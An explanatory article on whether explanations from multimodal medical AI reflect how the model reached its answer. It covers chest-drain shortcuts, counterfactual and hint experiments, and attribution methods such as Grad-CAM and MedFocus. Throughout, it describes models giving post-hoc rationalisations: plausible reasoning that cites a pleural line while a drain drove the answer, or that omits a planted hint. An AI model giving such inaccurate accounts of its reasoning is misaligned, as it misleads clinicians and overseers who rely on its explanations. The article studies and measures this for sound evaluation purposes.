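# Explanations from multimodal medical AI, and whether they reflect how the model reached its answer

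## Plausible and faithful explanations, and how the difference is tested

Many medical AI systems are multimodal, meaning they take more than one kind of input, or modality, such as chest X-rays, clinical notes, laboratory values, and recordings of the heart and lungs. Many of these systems return an explanation with the diagnosis, such as a coloured overlay on the image or a paragraph of reasoning. Clinicians will naturally assume that the explanation shows why the system reached its diagnosis. Researchers test whether it does by changing part of the model's input and observing what happens to the answer.

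Most of the systems that write their explanations in prose are vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. An encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its visual content. A small network called the projector converts the vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its reply from the converted vectors and the question. LLaVA-Med, one of two medical models examined in *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026), is built this way, with Mistral-7B as its language model. An audio-language model works the same way, with an encoder for sound. Nothing in this design guarantees that a given sentence in the reply depends on the image. Radiology reports on collapsed lungs often mention certain signs, and a language model trained on such reports can produce the usual phrase whether or not the sign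 is in the image.

Developers get explanations from medical models in four main ways. The first is a heat map, which marks the image regions that mattered most according to an attribution method, a procedure that assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. Grad-CAM is the best-known attribution method. The second is stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. In the third, an attribution method scores the inputs and a language model turns the scores into prose for the clinician. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) treats the scoring and the narration as separate points of failure, since an error in either one makes the explanation misleading. The fourth builds named concepts into the model, which first scores findings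 that a clinician would recognise, such as an enlarged heart, and then computes its answer from those scores.

### Two properties that come apart

The terms used to judge all of these explanations come from research on text-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They thought this might be the worst case, and a physician could be misled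 in the same way.

Expert ratings alone cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because a radiologist cannot see what determined the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people could see this, they would not need the explanation. The radiologist can only compare the text with the film and with medical knowledge, so a high rating means that the text is consistent with both. Scoring explanations against reference texts written by experts has the same problem, because those texts record how a doctor would argue for the answer. Better decisions by users would not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, even though none of the highlights would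 show how the model reached its answer.

A medically correct explanation can be unfaithful. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. A heat map highlights the hazy parts of the lung, and a second method highlights the word "cough" in the note. Doctors associate both with pneumonia. But the model may have relied on "cough" alone, because the word often accompanies pneumonia labels in its training data, and neither method would reveal this. An explanation that gives a different reason from the one the model used is a post-hoc rationalisation. Expert ratings can also penalise faithful explanations. If a model relied on something medically irrelevant and reported it accurately, a panel of radiologists would rate its explanation poorly, even though that explanation would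 be the most useful to have.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find some input where the two diverge. They call for assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, and on particular inputs. The experiments on medical systems mostly follow that advice, since they report rates over many cases.

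### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. On an X-ray, the edge of the collapsed lung can appear as a thin line, called the pleural line. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. The tube is far easier to see than the line, and X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in hospital archives often come from patients who already have a drain.

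That makes the drain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data without being medical evidence for it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists it with pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19. The clearest measurement is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a standard image classifier on a public collection of 112,120 chest films and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed were very often those without drains. The team then labelled the test films for drains and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive film above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain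 and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the untreated ones, so a missed pneumothorax may put their lives at risk.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also finds this effect, attributing much of a gap in pneumothorax detection between male and female patients to how often each group had drains. When the frequency of drains was balanced, the gap was no longer significant. The problem remains current, since *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses drains and pneumothorax as a test case for methods that aim to remove shortcuts.

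Those classifiers produce a score without a written explanation. Suppose that a vision-language model has learned the same shortcut. In this invented example, the film shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, with a faint pleural line, and a drain lower down. The model writes that a pleural line is visible at the left apex and answers "pneumothorax", but only the drain determined its answer. A radiologist would approve both the diagnosis and the sentence about the line, because both are correct.

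The invented example resembles real outputs. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) quote a reply in which MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model from 2025, correctly reports a pneumothorax and cites "a visible pleural line". When they showed the same model 150 pneumothorax X-rays, it reported a chest drain in 54% of them. That figure does not show whether the model relied on drains to reach its answers, or what else may have produced them.

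For the invented model, let the probability of "pneumothorax" respond to various changes as follows.

| What the experimenter changes | Probability of "pneumothorax" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | Yes |
| A plain grey image replaces the film | 0.08 | No |
| A healthy patient's film, without a drain, replaces it | 0.05 | No |
| The film stays, slightly rotated | 0.93 | Yes |
| An editor erases the pleural line and keeps the drain | 0.92 | Yes |
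| An editor erases the drain and keeps the pleural line | 0.21 | No |
| The stated reasoning now denies a pleural line | 0.90 | Yes |
| The prompt adds that a senior radiologist sees no pneumothorax | 0.30 | No |

### Removing or swapping an input

The bluntest experiment takes away a whole modality. Agarwal writes the influence of modality *m* as the size of the resulting change in output:

Δf_m = | f(x) − f(x₋ₘ) |

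Here f(x) is the model's output on the complete input x, and x₋ₘ is the same input with modality *m* replaced by something neutral, such as a blank image or an empty text. If the output is a choice among fixed answers, f can be the probability of one of them. For the invented film, the influence of the image is |0.94 − 0.08| = 0.86, which is large, so the model passes. This correctly shows that its answer depends on the image. But blanking the image removes both the drain and the pleural line, so the formula does not separate their effects.

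The neutral replacement can also distort the result. All five models in Kale and Bajwa's audit answered "no" to every question about a grey image, so a change from "yes" to "no" on grey might only reflect that default answer. Kale and Bajwa left the grey image out of their measure and swapped in another patient's film with the opposite label, taken from the same direction. As a control, they made harmless changes to the original: a two-degree rotation, slight brightening and some compression. Their grounding score is the share of answers that flip after the swap minus the share that flip after the harmless changes. MedGemma-4B scored 0.418 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.075, so the measure does separate models that use the film from models that mostly do not. But the hypothetical drain-detector would also score very well. A film without pneumothorax usually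 has no drain, so the swap would flip the detector's answer, while the slight rotation would not.

A removal test gives its strongest evidence when the answer stays the same without the image, because the model then did not need whatever the explanation describes in it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist built a measure for cases where a model makes claims about what the image shows but gives the same answer whether the image is real, blank or shuffled. Redundant inputs make the result harder to interpret. If the invented model also receives a clinical note that reads "drain placed for pneumothorax", it might answer correctly from the film alone or from the note alone. Removing either input then has almost no effect on the answer, although the model may have used both.

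Removal can also test a model's claims about its own dependence on an input. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models one of two inputs, asked each what it would answer if the other were restored, and then restored it. Answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and condition. The ten included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the weakness is not limited to old or small models, though none of the tasks was medical. Javadov and colleagues cite a view that experiments looking only at outputs establish self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's words and its behaviour, and do not examine its internal computation. They accept this limit and call their standard behavioural faithfulness. An explanation that meets this standard is still useful to a clinician, because it at least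 predicts when the answer would have been different.

### Editing one detail of the input

A counterfactual edit changes one clinical detail and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. For the invented model, this test shows that the explanation is unfaithful. Erasing the pleural line, which the explanation cites, moves the probability by 0.02, so that sign was not needed. The drain, which the explanation leaves out, was decisive, because erasing it moves the probability by 0.73 and reverses the answer.

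An experimenter needs both edits, and has to think of the second one. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates the first kind. Its procedure treats the explanation as a hypothesis, extracts the visual concepts it names, paints them out of the image and checks whether the answer and explanation change. On the invented film, it would erase the pleural line, find that the answer stayed the same and mark the explanation as a failure. It would not find the drain, because the explanation doesn't mention it.

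*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests whether explanations mention the objects that affect a model's answer. One model picks an object in the image, regardless of what the explanation mentions, and a separate editing model removes it. The score is the correlation between how far the answer probabilities shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. Across eight open models and thousands of ordinary photographs, explanations sometimes left out objects whose removal shifted the answer a great deal and mentioned objects that hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer tracked the shifts better than reasoning written before it, so the order alone doesn't show whether an explanation is a rationalisation.

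The equivalent test for a heat map is to erase the highlighted region, which should change the answer, or to keep only that region, which should preserve it. *CheXthought* (2026) reports an erasure experiment that chose the region by diagnosis rather than from a heat map. It blacked out the part of the X-ray relevant to each finding and counted how often models still reported the finding. MedGemma 1.5 still reported pneumothorax 75% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 41.6%. Something other than the covered region must have led to those reports. It could have been a drain elsewhere on the X-ray or a tendency to report pneumothorax on any X-ray, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

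The weak point of all such experiments is the edit. Software that erases a drain has to fill in the lung behind it, and if the filled-in patch looks odd, the model may be responding to that instead of the missing drain. *Counterfactual Tests* includes a control in which the same software redraws the image without removing anything, and this shifted the answers less than removing an object did. A manual check of 141 examples found both the edit and its description correct in 87.9%. That accuracy is good enough for averages over thousands of images but worryingly low for a conclusion about one patient.

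### Editing the stated reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, its written reasoning is part of the input from which it produces the answer. Researchers can therefore edit the reasoning, return it to the model and check whether the answer changes to match. For the invented film, they edit the sentence about the left apex to read that there is no pleural line. The model still answers "pneumothorax", with a probability of 0.90. The decision did not depend on that sentence, which looks very much like post-hoc rationalisation.

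Bhowal and Mahanta make the experiment stricter in two ways. They record beforehand which answer the altered reasoning implies, and when they score the edited reasoning, they count a change of answer only if the model switches to the one they recorded. They also feed back a paraphrase with no clinical change, to measure how much rewording alone affects the model.

If the answer does change with the edit, the result is harder to interpret. Medical vision-language models tend to follow text that someone supplies, so the model may just be following the edited text. The original reasoning may also have affected the answer while misreporting what the model used in the image. Suppose a chest drain leads the model to write that a pleural line is visible, and that this sentence then leads it to answer "pneumothorax". Editing the sentence would reverse the answer, but would not reveal that the drain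 had prompted the sentence. Editing the reasoning tests only whether the text affects the answer, and testing how the image affects the text requires editing the image. The method cannot test explanations that a model writes after it has answered.

### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, the researcher adds a cue that shouldn't settle the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to the suggested answer, its explanation should mention the remark. This method is useful because the researcher knows one real cause of the answer, having added it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used hints, among other methods, to test the faithfulness of explanations from commercial models that answer medical questions.

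Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the standard version of this test on three small models with text-only general-knowledge questions. In at least 80% of the switched answers, the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They argued against the usual conclusion that such reasoning is unfaithful. Reasoning compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so a missing hint may mean that the account is incomplete, not that its contents are false. Some of their evidence is strong. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in a fair share of the supposedly unfaithful cases, up to 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had influenced those answers. With 16 attempts, the chance that gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or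 formatting.

Their point holds when the question is whether the stated reasoning affects the answer. It is less reassuring in patient care, where a clinician reads one explanation rather than sixteen. If that explanation omits the decisive cause, it misleads the clinician, whatever the omission is called.

On the invented film, the remark about the senior radiologist lowers the probability of pneumothorax to 0.30. The model now answers "no" and writes that both lungs are fully expanded, without mentioning the colleague, so the experimenter scores the explanation as unfaithful. If the model had still answered "pneumothorax", the case would have been excluded from the count. In either case, the experiment would not detect the drain's influence, because it tests only the planted cue. A model that acknowledged every such remark could still cite pleural lines whenever it saw a drain.

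## Heat maps on chest X-rays

For the invented pneumothorax film, a faithful heat map would be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. It would be brightest over the chest drain, so a radiologist could see at a glance that the model had relied on the treatment instead of the disease. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) lists finding bias in training data among the uses of its method. Whether a heat map can reveal reliance on a drain depends on what the attribution method computes, and the common methods compute rather different things.

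### How Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion work

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image in successive layers. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter has found its pattern. Grad-CAM also needs an output to explain, such as the score y that the network gives to "pneumothorax". The program computes the gradient of y for every cell of every feature map, meaning the rate at which y would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of feature map A_k to get one weight for that map. Then it adds up the maps according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

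α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

heat map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

Grad-CAM sets the negative cells in its grid to zero, because they probably belong to other classes, and then stretches the grid over the X-ray. In the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A pleural line is far thinner than one cell. The output being explained can also be a word in a caption, so researchers can apply Grad-CAM to models that write text.

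A gradient computed only at the original X-ray can miss an important cue. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone determines the output. Similarly, if a model's score for a chest drain is already at its maximum, making the tube slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so the gradient at the tube is zero even if the score depends on it.

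Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ that contains no evidence, usually a black one, and moves in small steps to the real film x. The program computes the gradients at every step and accumulates them. The score of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the film. The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). For the invented film, with the plain grey image as the baseline, they would add up to 0.94 − 0.08 = 0.86. The factor in front of the integral has an awkward consequence on X-rays. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, and the air of a pneumothorax is nearly black. With a black baseline the method can hardly mark that air, however much the model relied on it.

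Occlusion needs no gradients. The program covers one small patch of the film, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the answer falls, then repeats this for each patch. The heat map shows the size of this drop at each patch. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produces very similar maps with far less computation. Occlusion is easy to interpret because it is a removal test repeated across the film. Like other removal tests, it can miss redundant evidence, such as two patches that each show enough of the drain.

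Well-founded methods can disagree in ways that no experiment will settle. Suppose an output equals the smaller of two inputs, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that rises to 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could rise, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

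### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps change when the model does, a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. In one experiment, they took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on everyday photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. In the other, they shuffled the labels on training images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps cannot reveal any real relationship between image and label.

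Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, did the same.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomizing the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost at once. Yet the shape of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible through several stages, because the formula multiplies by the pixel values and so carries the image into the map. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. On a chest film, edges include the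 ribs, the border of the heart, the pleural line and the drain, so a map that only traced edges could easily look like an explanation.

Later papers disagree about individual methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reply arguing that the outcome depends on the images. In that reply's tests, Guided Backpropagation also passed when several objects, or parts of objects, were combined in one picture. Whichever methods pass, a pass shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, and the map may still be wrong about which part of the X-ray mattered.

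### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

Medical studies more often compare the heat map with a region drawn by an expert. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist's box contains 2,000 pixels, the box around the bright part of the heat map contains 3,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both, the union is 2,000 + 3,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 pixels and the IoU is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%. Precision, the share of the heat map's box that is inside the radiologist's box, is 33%. Recall, the share of the radiologist's box that the heat map's box covers, is 50%. On a film of 10,000 pixels, a map that marks every pixel has a recall of 100% and an IoU of 20%, close to the first map's 25%, even though it doesn't single out any region.

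In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. All seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and it located findings better when the model was more confident. Its coarse grid would explain some of the trouble with small findings. The hit rate, a more lenient score, measures how often the brightest point of the map is inside the expert's outline. *MedicalPatchNet* applies it to the dataset that Saporta and colleagues released.

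In these results, the attribution methods may have located the evidence wrongly, or they may have correctly shown that the classifier was using something outside the outline. Measuring overlap cannot distinguish these explanations. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. They also objected to judging attributions against expert-drawn boxes, because an object's surroundings can legitimately contribute to the answer. In one of their examples, a photograph of a butterfly, the leaf was part of the evidence.

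High overlap is no more reassuring. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined several models that other groups had proposed for finding COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many such models had learned from collections in which the COVID-19 films and the other films came from different sources, so the disease coincided with differences in how hospitals had taken and processed the images. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as close to the worst possible confounding. They concluded that the models relied on these differences instead of on signs of disease. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* quotes DeGrave on another possible shortcut, in which a model detects that a patient is elderly and predicts COVID-19 because it is more common in older people. Models that depend on shortcuts are much less likely to work outside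 the setting where their developers trained and tested them.

Cues like these have no single location for a heat map to mark. A scanner's contrast setting affects every pixel, including those in the lungs. If the model picks up that contrast from lung tissue, an accurate heat map will be bright over the lungs, and a reader will think that the model found the infection. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* scores its heat maps by IoU with hand-drawn outlines of the lungs, and a contrast detector could score well on that measure. The invented drain detector would score badly if its heat map were faithful, because a bright drain hardly overlaps with an outline of the collapsed lung's edge. IoU with an expert's outline therefore measures plausibility. The literature often uses it as a general measure of quality. *Are Artificial Intelligence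 Models Listening Like Cardiologists?* does so for heart-sound recordings, and *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* calls one family of methods the most effective for medical imaging because it has the highest IoU (0.090).

### MedGround-Bench

An outline around a finding is a fairer standard for judging a heat map once the model's answer has been shown to depend on what is inside the outline. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) set out to collect such cases. They used the boxes drawn around findings in three public X-ray collections (ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR) to make 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They put every question to six open vision-language models: Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, Gemma 3 in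 two sizes, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma 1.5-4B.

They kept a question for a given model only if the model met three conditions. First, it had to answer correctly. Second, it had to reverse its answer when RadEdit, an image editor built for biomedical images, repainted the inside of the box without the finding. Third, it had to keep its original answer when RadEdit repainted everything outside the box, once with the instruction "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality". The second condition shows that the finding was necessary for the answer, and the third rules out a model that changes its answer whenever software has altered the image.

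MedGround-Bench's filters would remove the hypothetical drain detector if the box surrounds the pleural line and leaves out the drain. This is right for the benchmark because the box does not contain what determined the answer, but it also excludes the cases in which a heat map could have exposed this kind of shortcut.

Xiong and colleagues carried out the whole procedure in two modes. In direct mode, the prompt asked for a yes or no without explanation, and 1,880 combinations of model and question remained. In reasoning mode, the prompt asked the model to think step by step first, and 2,060 remained, for a total of 3,940 samples. The team then ran 11 existing attribution methods on them. Some use the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly it draws on each part of the input. Others use gradients, cover parts of the X-ray, or ask the model for the coordinates of its evidence.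 To compare a heat map with the expert's box, the team kept the brightest tenth of the map, removed tiny specks and drew boxes around the rest.

The six models have between 3 and 12 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. None is a closed commercial model, and the gradient and attention methods could not have run on one because they need access to values inside the model. Xiong and colleagues later tested one more open medical model, Lingshu-7B, and got similar results.

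### MedFocus

The attribution method MedFocus scores anatomical regions instead of pixels. It uses 11 regions, including each lung, each collarbone and the silhouette of the heart. To find them on a new film, the program starts from a normal film with known outlines. It computes how to move that film's brightness onto the new one with the least total movement, and carries the outlines along. This technique is called unbalanced optimal transport, where "unbalanced" means that the total brightness of the two films may differ, as it will when disease has changed the tissue. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, then refines the outlines.

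Next, the program blacks out the rectangle around one region c and shows the model the altered film together with the question and the model's own original output. It does not ask for a new answer. It measures how probable each token of the old output has become, a token being a word or a piece of one, and adds up the falls:

Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | film, q, y_<t) − log p(y_t | film without c, q, y_<t))

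Here q is the question, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t are the tokens before it. The max(0, …) drops any token that became more probable. The program also tries four pairs of regions, such as both lungs, and reports the box and name of the region or pair with the largest Δ_c. If the ratio exp(−Δ_c) stays at 0.75 or above for every region, it marks the whole film to indicate that no single region drove the answer.

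In direct mode, the output for the invented film is the single word "Yes", with a probability of 0.94. If blacking out the left lung lowers this to 0.10 and blacking out the right lung lowers it to 0.90, then Δ is log(0.94 / 0.10) = 2.24 for the left lung and 0.04 for the right, and the ratios are 0.11 and 0.96. MedFocus reports "left lung". That is accurate, and any radiologist would agree with it, but the rectangle around the left lung contains the pleural line and probably most of the drain, so the clinician still doesn't know which of them mattered. Xiong and colleagues show a real example. On a question about a foreign body or metal, the evidence occupied a very small area, but MedFocus marked large parts of the chest for all the models they compared. They attribute this to the vocabulary of regions, which could in principle include smaller ones.

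These are the direct-mode IoU scores, in per cent, for MedFocus and some of the other methods, averaged over the six models.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Keeping only the brightest tenth of each heat map could have put the older methods at a disadvantage, since many findings cover more than a tenth of the X-ray. So the team chose the best cut-off for three of those methods, separately for each model, using 144 questions outside the benchmark. This raised the average IoU to 25.3% for a method that uses a single set of attention weights, 25.8% for occlusion and 26.4% for integrated gradients, compared with 37.9% for MedFocus.

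Gradient-weighted attention has a recall of 99.9% to 100% on all three collections, which is hardly possible unless it marks nearly the whole film. Its average IoU, weighted by the number of samples from each collection, is about 26%. The three tuned methods therefore have about the same IoU as marking almost everything, while MedFocus is about 12 points higher. The tuned methods have higher precision than gradient-weighted attention, at 31 to 38% against about 26%, so their maps contain some information about location, though not much.

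### How far the benchmark favours MedFocus

Six models were tested on 6,170 questions in two modes, and only 3,940 of the 74,040 combinations (5.3%) passed the filters and entered the benchmark. The pass rate ranged from 1.4% for the smaller Qwen model on VinDR-CXR to 20.3% for MedGemma 1.5 on ImaGenome. In direct mode, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% passed all the filters. MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly, but 20% passed. All the questions concern findings that are present, so a model that tends to say yes will look accurate and then fail when its answer doesn't change after the edit.

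Failing a filter doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. RadEdit may have left traces of the finding behind, or the model may have used legitimate evidence outside the box. An enlarged heart, for instance, is identified by its width relative to the chest, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may exclude such cases. The results therefore describe a small and unusual set of correct answers for which the evidence was inside the expert's box. More than half of the direct samples come from the two MedGemma models.

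MedFocus also has much in common with the benchmark. Xiong and colleagues selected films on which altering a region changes the answer, and MedFocus searches for the region whose removal most affects the answer. Its 11 regions and its reference films come from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it has its highest score and widest lead. Judging by the precision of gradient-weighted attention, the boxes in ImaGenome cover about 39% of the film on average, compared with about 8% in VinDR-CXR. On VinDR-CXR, MedFocus beats occlusion by only 1.2 points of IoU, and occlusion is more precise, at 22% to 16%.

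The filters also raised the share of ImaGenome questions about findings that spanned more than two anatomical regions, from 27.8% to 44.7%. A large box probably passes the filters more easily, because repainting it removes more of the evidence and leaves less of the film outside to disturb. This shift favors a method whose smallest unit is an anatomical region over occlusion, which in this study covered squares of 8 by 8 pixels and could never remove a large finding all at once.

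The outlines account for much of MedFocus's lead. When Xiong and colleagues replaced only its regions with ones from Grounding DINO, a general object detector that drew very broad boxes, the IoU fell to 27.7%. In direct mode, MedFocus chose one or both lungs for most of the questions. The 11 methods did not include a fixed box around both lungs on every film, which would have been an informative comparison. Shared boxes cannot explain all of the lead, however, because MedFocus also leads by 10 points on PadChest-GR, which has its own annotations.

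### Black rectangles and long answers

Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that a model's score may drop on an altered image because its training included nothing similar. A chest film with a black rectangle over one lung is such an image. Xiong and colleagues ran a control on part of the direct set, blacking out a rectangle of the same size on the opposite side of the film's centre, where it did not overlap with the region MedFocus had chosen. The original answer's mean probability was 0.22 with the chosen region blacked out and 0.57 with the control region blacked out. They conclude that the model was responding to the loss of specific evidence rather than to the blackout itself.

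The difference is large enough to show that location matters, but it somewhat overstates how much. MedFocus had picked its region because blacking it out did the most damage, so a randomly placed rectangle was always likely to do less. The control also did damage. The median probability after it was 0.70 and the mean was 0.57, so the lower half of the films must have averaged 0.44 or less. The model had originally answered correctly on all of these films, so a black rectangle in the wrong place was apparently enough to overturn many of its answers. Some of the damage may have been real loss of evidence, since the mirror image of a rectangle on the left lung falls largely on the right lung, and many of the findings affected both.

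The team also tried realistic edits inside MedFocus, using RadEdit to paint healthy tissue over each region. The average IoU was then 32.3%, lower than with black rectangles but still well above the tuned methods, so MedFocus's lead does not depend entirely on unnatural images. Precision was almost the same with either kind of edit. Black rectangles gave a higher IoU because recall was higher, 78% against 65%, meaning that MedFocus covered more of the expert's box. This is weak evidence that black rectangles are the more faithful intervention, because larger regions produce the same gain.

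Most of the older methods did worse in reasoning mode than in direct mode, but MedFocus scored about the same, with 53.0% on ImaGenome in reasoning mode and 54.3% in direct mode. For every model, cases where MedFocus found no region that drove the output were much rarer in reasoning mode, and often almost absent on the benchmark's own samples. Xiong and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps leads a model to rely on anatomical evidence more consistently.

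Reasoning mode may appear to rely on anatomy more often because its outputs are longer, even if the image has no greater influence on the answer. Δ_c is a sum over all the tokens in the output, with no correction for length. A one-word answer crosses the threshold of 0.75 only if its probability falls by more than a quarter, whereas a hundred tokens of reasoning can cross it with an average fall of 0.3% per token. Any change to the film will make some tokens slightly less probable and others slightly more, and because the formula ignores the increases, small random falls add up. Larger rectangles presumably affect more tokens, which would fit with MedFocus picking the lungs even more often in reasoning mode.

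MedFocus can use the same sum to show which words depended most on a region. In one example, four models correctly answered that an X-ray showed surgical hardware, which was near the left shoulder. Gemma3-4B justified its answer with a thin white line from the breastbone towards the ribs, which it misidentified as a metal plate. The two MedGemma models described metal in the left shoulder, and the words that lost the most probability were tied to regions near the hardware.

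These word scores can understate how much the model's conclusion depended on the image, a limitation that Xiong and colleagues partly acknowledge. The model rereads its original text instead of writing a new one, so once that text mentions a metallic density, a final "yes" remains probable even if the metal is no longer visible. Xiong and colleagues also report the same-size control only for direct answers. Running it on reasoning outputs would show how much of the measured effect is specific to the chosen region.

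## Training models to write medical reasoning: MedThink and S-Chain

A researcher can compute a heat map from a finished model, but a model has to learn to write explanations. For most medical vision-language models, developers attach a written rationale to each image, question and answer, then train the model to reproduce the rationale along with the answer. A newer approach rewards the model for correct answers without specifying the reasoning. Studies of both approaches report how often the answers are correct, and some also report how well the model's bounding boxes or text agree with expert annotations. A model can improve on both measures without its explanations becoming more faithful to how it reached its answers.

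### Rationales written from the answer

*MedThink* (Gai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) started from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, three public collections of questions about medical images that had answers but no reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the reasoning from a prompt containing the image, the question and the correct answer. Experienced physicians then checked that each rationale was coherent, relevant to the question, and free of errors in common sense or medical knowledge. If GPT-4V failed three times, a physician wrote the rationale instead. As written, these criteria don't require a rationale to check that the findings it describes are visible in the image, though the physicians may well have checked.

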